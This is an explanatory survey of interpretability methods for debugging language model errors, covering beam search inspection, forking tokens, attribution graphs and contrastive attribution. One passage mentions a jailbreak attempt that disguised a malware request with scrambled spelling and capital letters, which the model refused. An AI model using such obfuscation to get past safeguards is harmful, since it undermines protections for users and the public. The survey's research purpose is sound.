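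To find out how much a user misses by reading only the final output, Spinner and colleagues ran two open models with about 3 billion parameters each and counted how often words related to the prompt, such as country names, appeared in each branch. They ranked the branches by how long each survived, with the final output at rank 0. In the longest run for one of the prompts, the final output contained 27 of these words, the branches of rank 1 contained 41, those of rank 2 contained 30, and those of ranks 3 and 4 contained only five in total. Spinner and colleagues conclude that a beam wider than four is rarely worth inspecting. The counts measure only whether words relate to the prompt, so they do not establish that the discarded branches were better answers.

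The beam search tree can show whether an error comes from the search or from the model's predictions. Spinner and colleagues asked a model which red berries grow on small green bushes, and "raspberries" was not among its three most probable answers. When they added an instruction not to use that word, it became the most probable answer. Widening the beam would probably not fix this error, because the unwanted word is already at the top of the list.

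In another case, the cause came before the first of the five stages. The prompt asked for India's GDP and ended with "A:". The model gave a reasonable answer when nothing followed the colon, but kept producing line breaks when a space was added. Spinner and colleagues suspect the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It normally joins a dollar sign with the space before it, so a prompt that already ends in a space prevents the usual token from coming next. Someone who eliminates stages one by one, starting with the encoder, would never check the tokenizer.

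### N-gram retrieval

*Understanding and Debugging Failures in N-Gram-Based Generative Retrieval* (Takacs, Bracher and Vakulenko, 2026) applies a similar approach to search engines. In generative retrieval, a language model receives a query and generates identifiers for relevant documents. The paper studies two systems, SEAL and MINDER, which use n-grams (short sequences of tokens from the documents' text) as identifiers. A passage's rank depends on the combined scores of the generated n-grams it contains.

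The web tool displays the top-ranked passages and colours the n-grams that contributed to each score. Green n-grams occur only in relevant passages, red ones only in irrelevant passages, and yellow ones in both. A developer can see whether a wrong passage ranked first because of a misleading phrase or because of words too common to separate relevant passages from irrelevant ones. The tool does not display the model's hidden states. It works only on queries whose relevant passages are already known.

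Takacs and colleagues listed possible failures at four stages: representing the documents, training, generating the identifiers, and writing a response. They then looked for some of these failures in the two systems' results on two standard collections of queries.

- About 85% of the generated identifiers were single tokens, which are often too common to single out a passage. Queries with a higher share of them had worse results.
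- Document titles supplied about 40% of SEAL's total score on a Wikipedia collection, which makes the system vulnerable to missing or poor titles.
- SEAL ranked a relevant passage first for 48.6% of results whose score was spread over many n-grams, but for only 29.6% of those dominated by a single n-gram.
- The rate was 75.0% when the answer to the query was among the generated n-grams and 34.9% when it was not.

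Takacs and colleagues infer from the last result that the model often recalls an answer from training and then finds text to match, instead of looking it up. Easy questions could also produce this pattern, since the model would be more likely both to know the answer and to find the right passage. The researchers suggest two causes for the single tokens, how the tokenizer splits words and a scoring rule that favours short identifiers, but do not determine which is responsible.

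Individual cases are sometimes clearer. For the query "who was the last king of scotland based on", SEAL retrieved only passages about Scottish monarchs, but the correct answer is the Ugandan president Idi Amin. The closest equivalent of the "dunkel" error is what Takacs and colleagues call false pruning. The search discards a correct identifier because its opening tokens score lower than those of an irrelevant document. They list it as a failure but do not measure how often it happens.

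### Models that sample

Current language models often choose tokens by sampling, or drawing them at random according to their probabilities. NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM documentation page *Sampling* lists the usual settings, including beam search. Temperature makes the probabilities more or less even before the draw. Top-k sampling draws only from the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p sampling only from the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

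With sampling, there is no search tree to inspect, and the same prompt can give a correct answer in one run and a wrong one in the next. In the invented example, the model would continue "it gets" with "to" in 36% of runs and with "dark" in 30%. The developer can look up the probability of the first wrong token. If it was 2%, sampling happened to pick an unlikely token, and a lower temperature or stricter top-p setting should help. If it was 90%, the model itself needs fixing, and further runs will mostly repeat the mistake.

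Repeated runs help check how typical an output is. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents GROVE, which merges many outputs for the same prompt into a graph. Each output is a path, and the paths join where the wording is the same and split where it differs. In user studies with 47, 44 and 40 participants, people judged the diversity of outputs more accurately with the graph, but a plain list was better for finding specific differences. The graph works best for short outputs with a similar structure, so it would be less suitable for long chains of reasoning.

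Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed a systematic version of the forced choice. They generate one answer and go through it token by token. At each position they substitute every alternative that the model considers reasonably probable, let the model complete the text many times, and record the final answers. If $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers after putting token *w* at position *t*, the overall distribution at that position is

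$$o_t = \sum_w p(x_t = w \mid x_{<t}) \, o_{t,w}$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before the position. Bigelow and colleagues use the question "Who is the current British head of state?" as an illustration. Suppose the model begins with "The current year is" and gives "2021" a probability of 0.6 and "2024" a probability of 0.4 (these numbers are invented). If 95% of the completions after "2021" name Queen Elizabeth, but only 5% of those after "2024" do, her overall share is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. Once the model has written "2021", the share jumps to 0.95. Such a jump marks a forking token, where the choice of one token largely settles the answer.

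Bigelow and colleagues found forking tokens in many of GPT-3.5's answers across seven tasks. In one case, the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, was the most probable outcome until token 34, when nearly all the probability moved to another actress, Mia Sara. Some forks occurred at punctuation marks or spaces, where a reader is unlikely to look for an error. The method takes a lot of computation, since a 200-token answer with three alternatives per position and 30 completions for each would require 18,000 completions.

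Checking only positions with high entropy, where the model spreads its probability over several tokens, takes less computation. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) found that this often picks out harmless choices, such as between "company" and "company's", and that completing the text from each alternative is a better way to find the tokens that matter. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes three maths problems in which a small Llama model went wrong at a single token. In one, the model put a comma after "There are 4 friends" and left out the birthday host. The token that led to the correct answer already ranked second or third, like "dark", and reducing the model's bias toward frequent tokens moved it to the top. The paper presents these cases as illustrations and doesn't claim to have traced how the token caused the result.

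Both kinds of forced choice require access to the model's probabilities. GenerAItor needs the full distribution, so it works only with open models. The method of Bigelow and colleagues needs only the most probable tokens at each position, which some commercial services provide. Neither can locate a fault within the prediction stage. If a decoder-only transformer gives the wrong token a probability of 90%, the fault could lie in any of its attention heads or feed-forward blocks.

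## Selecting the components that mattered for one prediction

When the search works properly and the model still gives a wrong token a high probability, the developer has to look inside the prediction stage. A fixed list of parts is little help there because the parts that matter vary with the kind of text. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) measured how much each attention head and feed-forward block of Meta's Llama 2-7B contributed on 1,000 sentences from each of several kinds of text. The heads that mattered most for addition were among the least important on general web text. Code and non-English text relied on still other heads, and several heads were active for addition but not for subtraction, or the reverse.

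A display of the heads that matter most on ordinary English would therefore omit the heads that do the arithmetic and mainly show general-purpose ones, such as those that copy information from the previous token or join the pieces of a split word. These heads contribute to so many predictions that showing them does little to explain any particular error.

### Tracing a prediction backwards

Ferrando and Voita's method treats the computation behind each prediction as a graph whose nodes are the hidden states. The links are the operations that carry information from one state to another. The algorithm works from the output down:

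1. Start at the final hidden state of the position where the model makes the prediction.
2. List the vectors that add up to this state. After a feed-forward block there are two, the previous state and the block's output. After an attention block there are many, the previous state and one vector for every pairing of a head with a source token.
3. Compute the contribution of each vector to the sum.
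4. Drop every vector whose contribution does not exceed the pruning threshold τ.
5. Repeat from the states that supplied the remaining vectors, until the trace reaches the input tokens.

The LM Transparency Tool draws the links that remain. Ferrando and Voita tried the method on GPT-2 Small, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The routes consisted largely of heads that earlier researchers had identified for this task. They also included several general-purpose heads, which disappeared when Ferrando and Voita compared the results with those for similar sentences containing three different names.

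The earlier researchers used activation patching, which replaces a model's internal values with values from another run and needs a new run for each replacement. Ferrando and Voita claim that their method is about 100 times faster. It took 5 seconds on this task, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated form of patching, on 50 examples. They took the 8-minute figure from the ACDC paper, so the two times may have been measured on different hardware.

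### The contribution score

The score measures how close each vector is to the sum. If $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, then

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\ 0)$$

$$\text{contribution}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the L1 length, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's numbers. Suppose that three vectors add up to (2, −1), which has a length of 3:

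| Vector | Distance from the sum | Proximity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, −0.5) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.625 |
| (0.6, −0.6) | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.375 |
| (−0.1, 0.1) | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |

The third vector's distance from the sum is greater than the sum's length, so its proximity would be −0.2, which the formula raises to zero. The graph shows the first two vectors at τ = 0.3, only the first at τ = 0.5, and none at τ = 0.7, so the trace stops there.

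Real thresholds are much lower because there are many more vectors. Ferrando and Voita used values between 0.01 and 0.04. Since the contributions to a state add up to 1, no more than 24 vectors can exceed 0.04, however many heads the model has. This limit keeps the graph readable but may hide an effect that many heads share. At the end of a 1,000-token prompt, a layer with 32 heads adds 32,000 vectors, one for each head and source token. If 100 of these contributed 0.008 each, they would supply 80% of the result, and a threshold of 0.01 would remove them all.

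Ferrando and Voita remove weak vectors before adding up the heads that connect the same two states, but they noticed no significant difference when they changed this. Feed-forward blocks tend to score higher than heads because the method counts each block as one undivided vector. A separate threshold for each kind of component might help, but they did not try it.

### When the right answer was suppressed

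A vector that pushes against the result can get a contribution of zero, like the third one in the table. This matters little when the vector is small, but a component can cause an error by reducing support for the right answer. In another invented example, suppose the first number in a state measures support for the wrong answer and the second measures support for the right one. (The numbers in real hidden states seldom have such simple meanings.) The state is (3, 4) before the last feed-forward block, so the right answer has more support. The block adds (0, −3), the state becomes (3, 1), and the model gives the wrong answer.

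The final state has a length of 4. The earlier state is 3 away from it, which gives a proximity of 1, while the block's vector is 7 away and gets zero. The graph therefore attributes the whole result to the earlier state and omits the block that caused the error, whatever threshold is used.

The LM Transparency Tool lets the developer work around this by clicking on a hidden state to see which vocabulary tokens the block just before it most promoted and suppressed. If they check the states above the last token one by one, they may find the right answer among the suppressed tokens, even where the graph shows no contribution from the block that suppressed it. But they would have to suspect suppression before looking there.

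### Opening heads and neurons

The first view shows only attention links and feed-forward blocks. If the developer clicks on a link, the tool shows which head was most responsible for it and how much the others contributed. Selecting a head shows separate maps of its attention weights and its contributions. These can differ because a head may attend mostly to one token but take a vector from it that adds almost nothing to the result. Clicking on a feed-forward block lists the neurons that contributed most to this step, which may not be the most active ones.

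*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that many neurons are irrelevant even inside components that coarser methods identify as important. Examining a component's neurons is therefore worthwhile before attributing an error to the whole component. The developer can also check which tokens a head or neuron promotes. Ferrando and Voita did a similar analysis of the weights of heads that specialize in code and found that one promotes variants of "return" and another promotes terms such as "iOS" and "Xcode".

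Some odd patterns in the graph are normal. At the first full stop in a text, nearly all the blocks in Llama 2's middle layers contribute almost nothing, so the hidden state passes through almost unchanged. For later tokens, the full stop then acts like the marker at the start of a text. This happens even when the full stop belongs to an abbreviation, as in "St. Thomas". Ferrando and Voita leave open whether this pattern ever causes bad output, so an empty column above a full stop is not enough to explain an error.

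Tufanov and colleagues tested the tool on models with up to 30 billion parameters and warn that it might not work with larger ones that need several machines. They suggest using it to examine hallucinations, or to check whether a model computes an answer or recalls it from memory, but they do not use it to diagnose a real error. By default, it supports GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, all released before 2024.

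### Attribution graphs

Even a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a developer may know that it mattered without knowing what it was doing. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a report from Anthropic, therefore traces features, which are learned units that more often have one recognizable meaning. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network trained to reproduce the output of the model's feed-forward blocks using only a few active features at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones.

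Substituting the transcoder for the feed-forward blocks gives a replacement model. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, and with it the replacement model's most probable next token matched the original's about 50% of the time. The test covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, since very predictable tokens would have made it too easy.

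A model whose output differs from the original's half the time would be unreliable for explaining a particular error, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local version for each prompt. They add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce as fixed error terms, and freeze the attention weights and rescaling steps at their values from the original run. The local version produces exactly the same output as the original for that prompt, although it may compute it by a different mechanism.

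The attribution graph displays this local version. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. The strength of a link from a feature is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is its weight on the target for this prompt. The links into a feature add up to the input that determines whether it becomes active.

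In one example, the model receives "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path passes through features that promote the word's initial in the correct position, then through features that promote "DAG" as a whole. If the model had written "DAC", a developer could check whether the path from "Group" was missing or whether another path had overridden it.

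### How the graph is pruned

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. The pruning procedure takes the absolute value of each link and scales the links into each node so that they add up to 1. It then calculates how much each node influences every other node through all possible paths:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Here *A* is the matrix of scaled links and *I* is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct links, the second covers paths with two links, and so on. In an invented example, a feature for "Group" supplies 0.9 of the input to a "say DAG" feature, which supplies 0.8 of the input to the output token. The path from "Group" to the output then has a strength of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, even if there is no direct link.

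The procedure ranks the nodes by their total influence on the candidate outputs and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together account for 80% of that influence. A similar step keeps the links that account for 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the links.

Ferrando and Voita's method applies its threshold to each link separately, so it can drop a component that affects the output through many weak routes. An attribution graph can keep such a component because its weak routes are added together. It can also keep links that count against an output, because the procedure ignores sign when ranking links. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph includes negative links from basketball features to the output "football".

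The ranking can still leave out the links that suppressed the right answer, because it weights each candidate output by its probability. If those links have pushed the right answer down to 2%, they count for little. The graph also shows only active features by default. Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features that other features switch off when the model recognizes a name. To explain a hallucinated answer, a developer would need to know why these features were inactive, but the graph omits them. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, such as Michael Jordan and the invented "Michael Batkin".

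### How much the graph leaves unexplained

The best transcoder for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, averaged across layers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the error was 21.7% even with 30 million features. The graph represents whatever the transcoder misses as error nodes. These nodes have links to later nodes but no incoming links, so a backward trace stops when it reaches one.

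Ameisen and colleagues measure the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt through features rather than ending in an error node. In one example graph the share was 0.61, which leaves 39% unexplained. For the same prompt, it was only 0.37 with simpler transcoders that treat each layer separately. A more lenient measure, completeness, gives partial credit for important nodes whose inputs come mostly from features or tokens. Completeness was 0.80 for the first graph and 0.78 for the second.

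The unexplained share can be far larger for unusual inputs, which are often the ones that need debugging. In one test, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes above the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from.

Frozen attention weights leave a different gap, because the graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the tokens after "(B)" when that option is correct, but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. If the model had chosen 1776, the graph would probably not have explained that choice either.

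### Open tools and newer graphs

The open library *circuit-tracer* computes attribution graphs, displays them in the same browser interface as Anthropic's papers, and lets the user change the value of a feature and see the effect on the output. It requires a model with trained transcoders, and training them can take a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that, on one H100 processor, a transcoder with 2 million features would take about 210 hours for Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and one with 5 million features would take about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a newer library for cross-layer transcoders and their graphs, while *ADAG* (2026) builds its graphs from the model's own neurons.

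Later projects have used different selection rules, and some discard components before drawing the graph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits the calculation to the 7,500 most influential features, because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory, and then prunes the result for display. Relaxing the display threshold cannot restore a feature left out of the calculation. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images and text. It removes links below a fixed strength and has human experts derive the final circuit.

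An older method, from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), extends paths one link at a time and keeps only the strongest *N* at each length. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) adapts it to build a separate graph for each step of a written chain of reasoning, so a developer investigating an error in the fourth step needs only that step's graph.

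After pruning, a graph may still contain hundreds of nodes, and someone has to interpret them. Ameisen and colleagues label the features and group similar ones by hand, and they admit making many mistakes, even for simple addition. They thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features automatically to reduce this work, ADAG generates descriptions, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models for the labelling. Automatic labels could contain the same kind of mistake, so a developer should look at the texts that activate a feature before relying on its label.

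The method has also spread beyond language models. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces features in the image generator FLUX.1 and warns that a graph can be internally consistent but still mispredict the original model's behavior. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports experimenting with attribution graphs as practical tools during its alignment assessment, alongside other interpretability methods.

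### Starting from the correct answer

Ju, Park and Lee (2023), in *NeuroInspect*, avoid part of the suppression problem by asking what would have to change for the model to be right. Their tool debugs image classifiers. The last layer of such a network turns a list of neuron activations *f* into a score for each class. For every misclassified image, the tool searches for a small adjustment *ω* to these activations that would make the model choose the correct class *y*, by minimizing

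$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE}(h_t(f + \omega), y) + \lambda_1 |\omega|_1 + \lambda_2 |\omega|_2$$

where $h_t$ is the last layer and $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ falls as the correct class becomes more probable. The other two terms penalize large adjustments and favour ones that involve few neurons.

A positive value in *ω* means that a neuron was too weak for the correct class, and a negative value that it was too strong. The tool takes the five highest-ranked neurons for each image and counts how often each one appears across all the mistakes in a class. If a classifier fails to recognize waterbirds photographed in a forest, and the adjustment keeps strengthening a neuron that responds to water, the model has probably learned to rely on the background instead of the bird. A method that traced only the wrong answer could miss this neuron because it was barely active.

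The developer then looks at pictures of only the selected neurons. Since one neuron may respond to animal faces, round holes and diagonal lines, the tool generates a separate picture for each class, designed to activate both the neuron and the class. The tool uses CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, to keep the pictures recognizable, and a mask to hide the areas that do not activate the neuron. In a survey, eight computer-vision practitioners chose which picture was easiest to understand, and they picked these over two alternatives 80% of the time. This does not show that the pictures help people find errors.

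Ju and colleagues tested the tool on a standard dataset in which 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. After viewing pictures for 30 of the network's 2,048 neurons, they picked six that represented water or forest. They retrained the last layer to reduce those neurons' influence on the predicted class.

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background |
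|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 91.73% | 66.04% |
| NeuroInspect | 91.35% | 68.38% |
| NeuroInspect, saved version chosen by lowest class accuracy | 90.65% | 72.43% |
| DISC, which uses an external set of concept images | 89.78% | 83.64% |

The gain suggests that the selected neurons contributed to the error, but much of the problem remained. DISC repaired far more of it, but it needed additional data and its average accuracy was slightly lower. NeuroInspect did better on flower photographs. Editing three neurons raised accuracy on the worst class from 33.33% to 58.33%, while average accuracy fell only from 84.66% to 84.26%. One neuron on this dataset responded to a watermark in photographs of sweet peas, a fault the developer could also fix by cleaning the images.

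NeuroInspect examines only the neurons that feed the last layer, so it cannot show which earlier part made them too weak or too strong. It also needs the correct label for every mistake. For language models, contrastive attribution similarly compares the wrong token with the right one.

### Setting the threshold

Ameisen and colleagues call their own thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand to keep the graphs manageable without losing important paths. For another acronym prompt, they compared four settings, counting pruned nodes as unexplained:

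| Share of influence to keep | Nodes in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A higher setting shows more here, whereas a higher τ in the LM Transparency Tool shows less. Lowering the setting from 0.95 to the default removes 181 of the 236 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.17. The smaller graph is much easier to read, but 30% of the important inputs, as completeness measures them, are then missing or unexplained.

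No threshold is right for every error, so the developer should try several and check whether the diagnosis holds. Writing the diagnosis down first, including the components involved, makes clear what would count against it. If the diagnosis is right, those components should be among the last to disappear as the threshold gets stricter. With a looser threshold, the developer should look for a second route to the wrong answer or a link that opposes that answer.

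Suppose a model names the wrong person. With τ = 0.04, the graph shows a single head copying the name from the previous sentence, with a contribution of 0.05, and the developer concludes that this head caused the error. At τ = 0.03, a second head appears, copying the same name from a document title with a contribution of 0.035. Everything that feeds the second head also appears, because the higher threshold had stopped the trace before it reached that head. The first diagnosis was incomplete, and the model might still give the wrong name if the developer disabled only the first head.

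If the diagnosis changes with every small adjustment, the developer should treat it as a guess and compare graphs for several similar errors before changing the model. A stable diagnosis is more credible, but this check covers only components the threshold can reveal. If the right answer ranks unexpectedly low, the developer should check the suppressed tokens at each layer, including layers where the graph shows no contributing block.

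## Testing whether the displayed components caused the error

A component can stay in the graph at every threshold and still have little to do with the mistake. Many components support the wrong token only because they would support any plausible word in that position. To separate them from the components that caused the error, the developer has to ask why the model produced the wrong token instead of the right one.

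Contrastive attribution answers this by dividing up the wrong token's lead, which is its score before the softmax minus the right token's score:

$$\Delta\ell = \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \ell_{\text{right}}$$

Each token's score is a sum of terms, one per component, so the lead is too. A component's contribution to the lead is what it adds to the wrong token's score minus what it adds to the right token's. Suppose that a model completes "She is his wife and he is her" with "brother" instead of "husband", with these invented numbers:

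| Component | Added to "brother" | Added to "husband" | Contribution to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1.1 | 0.2 | +0.9 |
| Head B | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.3 |
| Feed-forward block C | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| Feed-forward block D | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.9 | 3.1 | +0.8 |

A lead of 0.8 makes "brother" about 2.2 times as probable as "husband". The display omits block D because it raises both words' scores equally, perhaps by promoting male relatives in general. A method that explained only the score for "brother" would have ranked block D first. Removing head A should change the lead to −0.1, putting "husband" narrowly ahead, unless other components compensate.

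The score also counts suppression of the right answer. In the earlier example, a feed-forward block took 3 away from the right answer and left the wrong one unchanged. The graph gave the block a contribution of zero, but its contribution to the wrong answer's lead is +3.

The result depends on which correct token the developer compares with the error. Ferrando and colleagues point out that tokens with equivalent meanings often compete for probability. If "spouse" would also have been correct, the developer should compare "brother" with that word as well.

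Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied this kind of comparison to language models, scoring input tokens instead of components. Their most direct method erases one input token at a time and measures how much the lead of the model's choice over the alternative shrinks. A positive score means the token favoured the model's choice. Since this takes a separate run for every token, they also used gradients to estimate the scores.

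In one example, GPT-2 completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary explanation attributes this mostly to "from", which only accounts for the "-ing" ending. The important word is "dog" when explaining why GPT-2 chose "barking" over "crying", and "stop" when explaining why it chose "barking" over "walking". Yin and Neubig also found that when GPT-2 chose a pronoun of the wrong gender, a gender-neutral name or a word of the opposite gender earlier in the text had often influenced the choice.

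Ten graduate students then guessed which of two words the model had preferred. Contrastive explanations raised their accuracy from 64.0% to 65.6% with one method and from 63.1% to 64.6% with another. On the examples where the model was wrong, accuracy rose more, from 49.8% and 47.3% to 52.3% with both methods, but that is barely better than chance. The task also tested only whether the students could predict the model's choice, not whether they could find its cause.

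### Contrastive attribution on benchmark failures

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tested the approach on models' mistakes on four standard benchmarks. They collected 926 failures from small models in Alibaba's Qwen3 series. The failures they analysed in instruction following (IFEval), mathematics (MATH) and programming (EvalPlus) came from the 0.6-billion-parameter model. Those in GAIA2, which tests agents on long tasks, came from the 4-billion-parameter model. The GAIA2 inputs averaged 12,374 tokens, far longer than most attribution methods can handle.

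For each failure, four large language models proposed the first token that took the answer off course, and people checked the proposals on which at least two models agreed. The researchers then looked for a contrast token that would correct the answer if it replaced the wrong one. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the contrast token's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable, so the invented "brother" error would not have qualified.

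This stage eliminated most failures. Usable token pairs remained for 20.8% of the IFEval failures, 17.0% for GAIA2, 40.7% for MATH and 19.6% for EvalPlus. On three of the four benchmarks, the most common obstacle was the lack of a suitable contrast token. The study therefore covers errors that depend on a single token and provides little evidence about answers that go wrong gradually over several steps.

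Tan and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to explain the remaining cases. This method starts with the wrong token's lead over the right one at the output and passes it backwards, dividing the amount at each hidden state among the states that fed into it. The result at the input is a heatmap in which red tokens favoured the wrong choice and blue tokens favoured the right one. If the heatmap did not explain the error, the researchers built an attribution graph. Each node is the whole hidden state for one token at one layer, so the graph can show where the wrong token gained support but not which head or neuron supplied it.

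The heatmaps often showed that the model had given too little weight to an important word. In one IFEval case, the user asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, and the model wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against the comma, although it did in the 4-billion-parameter model.

For another prompt, the model had to repeat a request word for word and then suggest names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, it wrote "First", a word from the instructions, instead of opening the brackets. The heatmap showed strong support for both options. In the graph, support from the brackets in the prompt jumped from 6.72 to 14.0 at layer 16 and overtook support for "First". Support for "First" then rose sharply at layers 18, 20 and 23 and finished 5.25 ahead.

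The detailed analysis covers 57 clean failure traces: 21 from IFEval, 19 from EvalPlus and 17 from MATH. The heatmap was enough for 34 of them, and the other 23 went on to graph analysis. The percentages above imply about 145 usable cases on the same three benchmarks, and Tan and colleagues do not explain the difference.

They chart the outcomes by benchmark but do not state how many of the 23 the graphs explained. In an early round of labelling, the heatmap or the graph explained 35 cases, one more than the 34 later assigned to the heatmap alone. Some labels changed between the two counts, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the graphs added few explanations. Many MATH failures remained unexplained. In one, the model had calculated that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4 but gave 0 as the next digit instead of 1. Explaining this would probably require tracing individual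 neurons.

Deciding whether a display explains an error also involves judgement. Before discussing their criteria, two annotators agreed on 71.4% of IFEval cases, 50.0% of MATH cases and 47.4% of EvalPlus cases. After the discussion, their agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88.2%.

A developer cannot yet identify a kind of error from the shape of its graph. Tan and colleagues, who hoped to find such a link, sorted the 23 traces into three groups of 13, 3 and 7 by how the wrong token's support built up across the layers. They then regrouped the same traces by whether that support came from the marker at the start of the text, other tokens, or the final position itself. The two groupings agreed no better than chance, with an adjusted Rand index of −0.004 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

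The largest shifts in support usually came between layers 20 and 26 of the model's 28, so Tan and colleagues recommend trying interventions in the last six to eight layers. They report no such interventions themselves.

In 60 randomly chosen failures, they masked the highest-ranked input tokens one after another until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took 1.7 tokens on average and worked every time. With a plain gradient ranking, it took 3.7 tokens on average and failed in two cases. The better ranking evidently finds influential words, although the test didn't compare it with masking random tokens. Stopping the model from preferring the wrong token also doesn't repair the model. If it ignored "commas" in the instruction, masking "Shakespearean" might remove the comma from its output without making it follow the instruction.

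Larger Qwen3 models corrected many of the IFEval errors, and support in their heatmaps shifted toward the right token. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that the larger models improved for the intended reasons. However, part of the shift follows from the method, because the heatmap divides up one token's lead over the other, so most of the support should favour the right token when it is ahead. The change in the instruction's share is more informative, because it went from slightly favouring the wrong token to clearly opposing it.

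The code, Microsoft's *Debug-XAI*, includes a graph explorer that can trace either the top token alone or its lead over an alternative the user chooses. Comparing the two graphs for the same error shows how much of the first is irrelevant to the choice between the two tokens.

### Whether attention weights explain a prediction

Several of the translation tools draw attention weights as lines, with thicker lines for larger weights. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that it is often a mistake to treat the largest weight as the reason for an output. They reasoned that if attention explained a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the output. They tested recurrent networks that classify texts, answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another.

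In one example, a network gave a film review a score of 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative, and attended strongly to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed different attention weights that emphasized "was" instead, and the score was still 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights typically changed the score by only 0.006.

The weights also agreed poorly with the gradients, which estimate how sensitive the output is to each word. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, average agreement was about 0.4 for short film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, it was about 0.7 on both. A likely reason is that a recurrent encoder mixes each word with its neighbours before the model applies attention. The state at "was" already contains information about "waste", so moving weight between the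 two words changes the output little.

Other researchers found a similar pattern by removing words, according to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022). Removing the words with the highest attention weights usually affected the output more than removing those with the lowest, but the researchers often had to remove many words to change the decision. High attention was therefore only weak evidence that a word was important.

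Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation. A second set of attention weights that gives the same output does not prove the first set meaningless, since a prediction can have more than one explanation. They proposed four tests, the first of which replaces the attention weights with equal ones to see whether attention is necessary for the task. The second trains the model several times from different random starting points to measure how much the attention weights vary by chance. The third freezes the learned attention weights in a simpler network, and the fourth trains a whole model to make the same predictions with different attention weights.

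On some datasets, equal attention weights worked about as well as learned ones, so a heatmap of attention on those tasks would explain very little. But a simple network did much better with the frozen learned weights than when trained alone, so those weights had captured something useful about the words. The artificial alternatives did poorly in the same test. The weights a model learns are therefore not arbitrary, even though Jain and Wallace had shown that a prediction can stay the same when the weights change.

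Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would use attention as an explanation when saliency methods, such as gradients, are designed to measure the importance of the input. They also noted that most of the dispute concerned simple classifiers with a single attention mechanism, unlike transformers. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concluded that neither side had proved its case. Researchers still use attention as an explanation and sometimes test it. For example, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) removes the sentences with the highest attention scores from a legal case to see whether the prediction changes.

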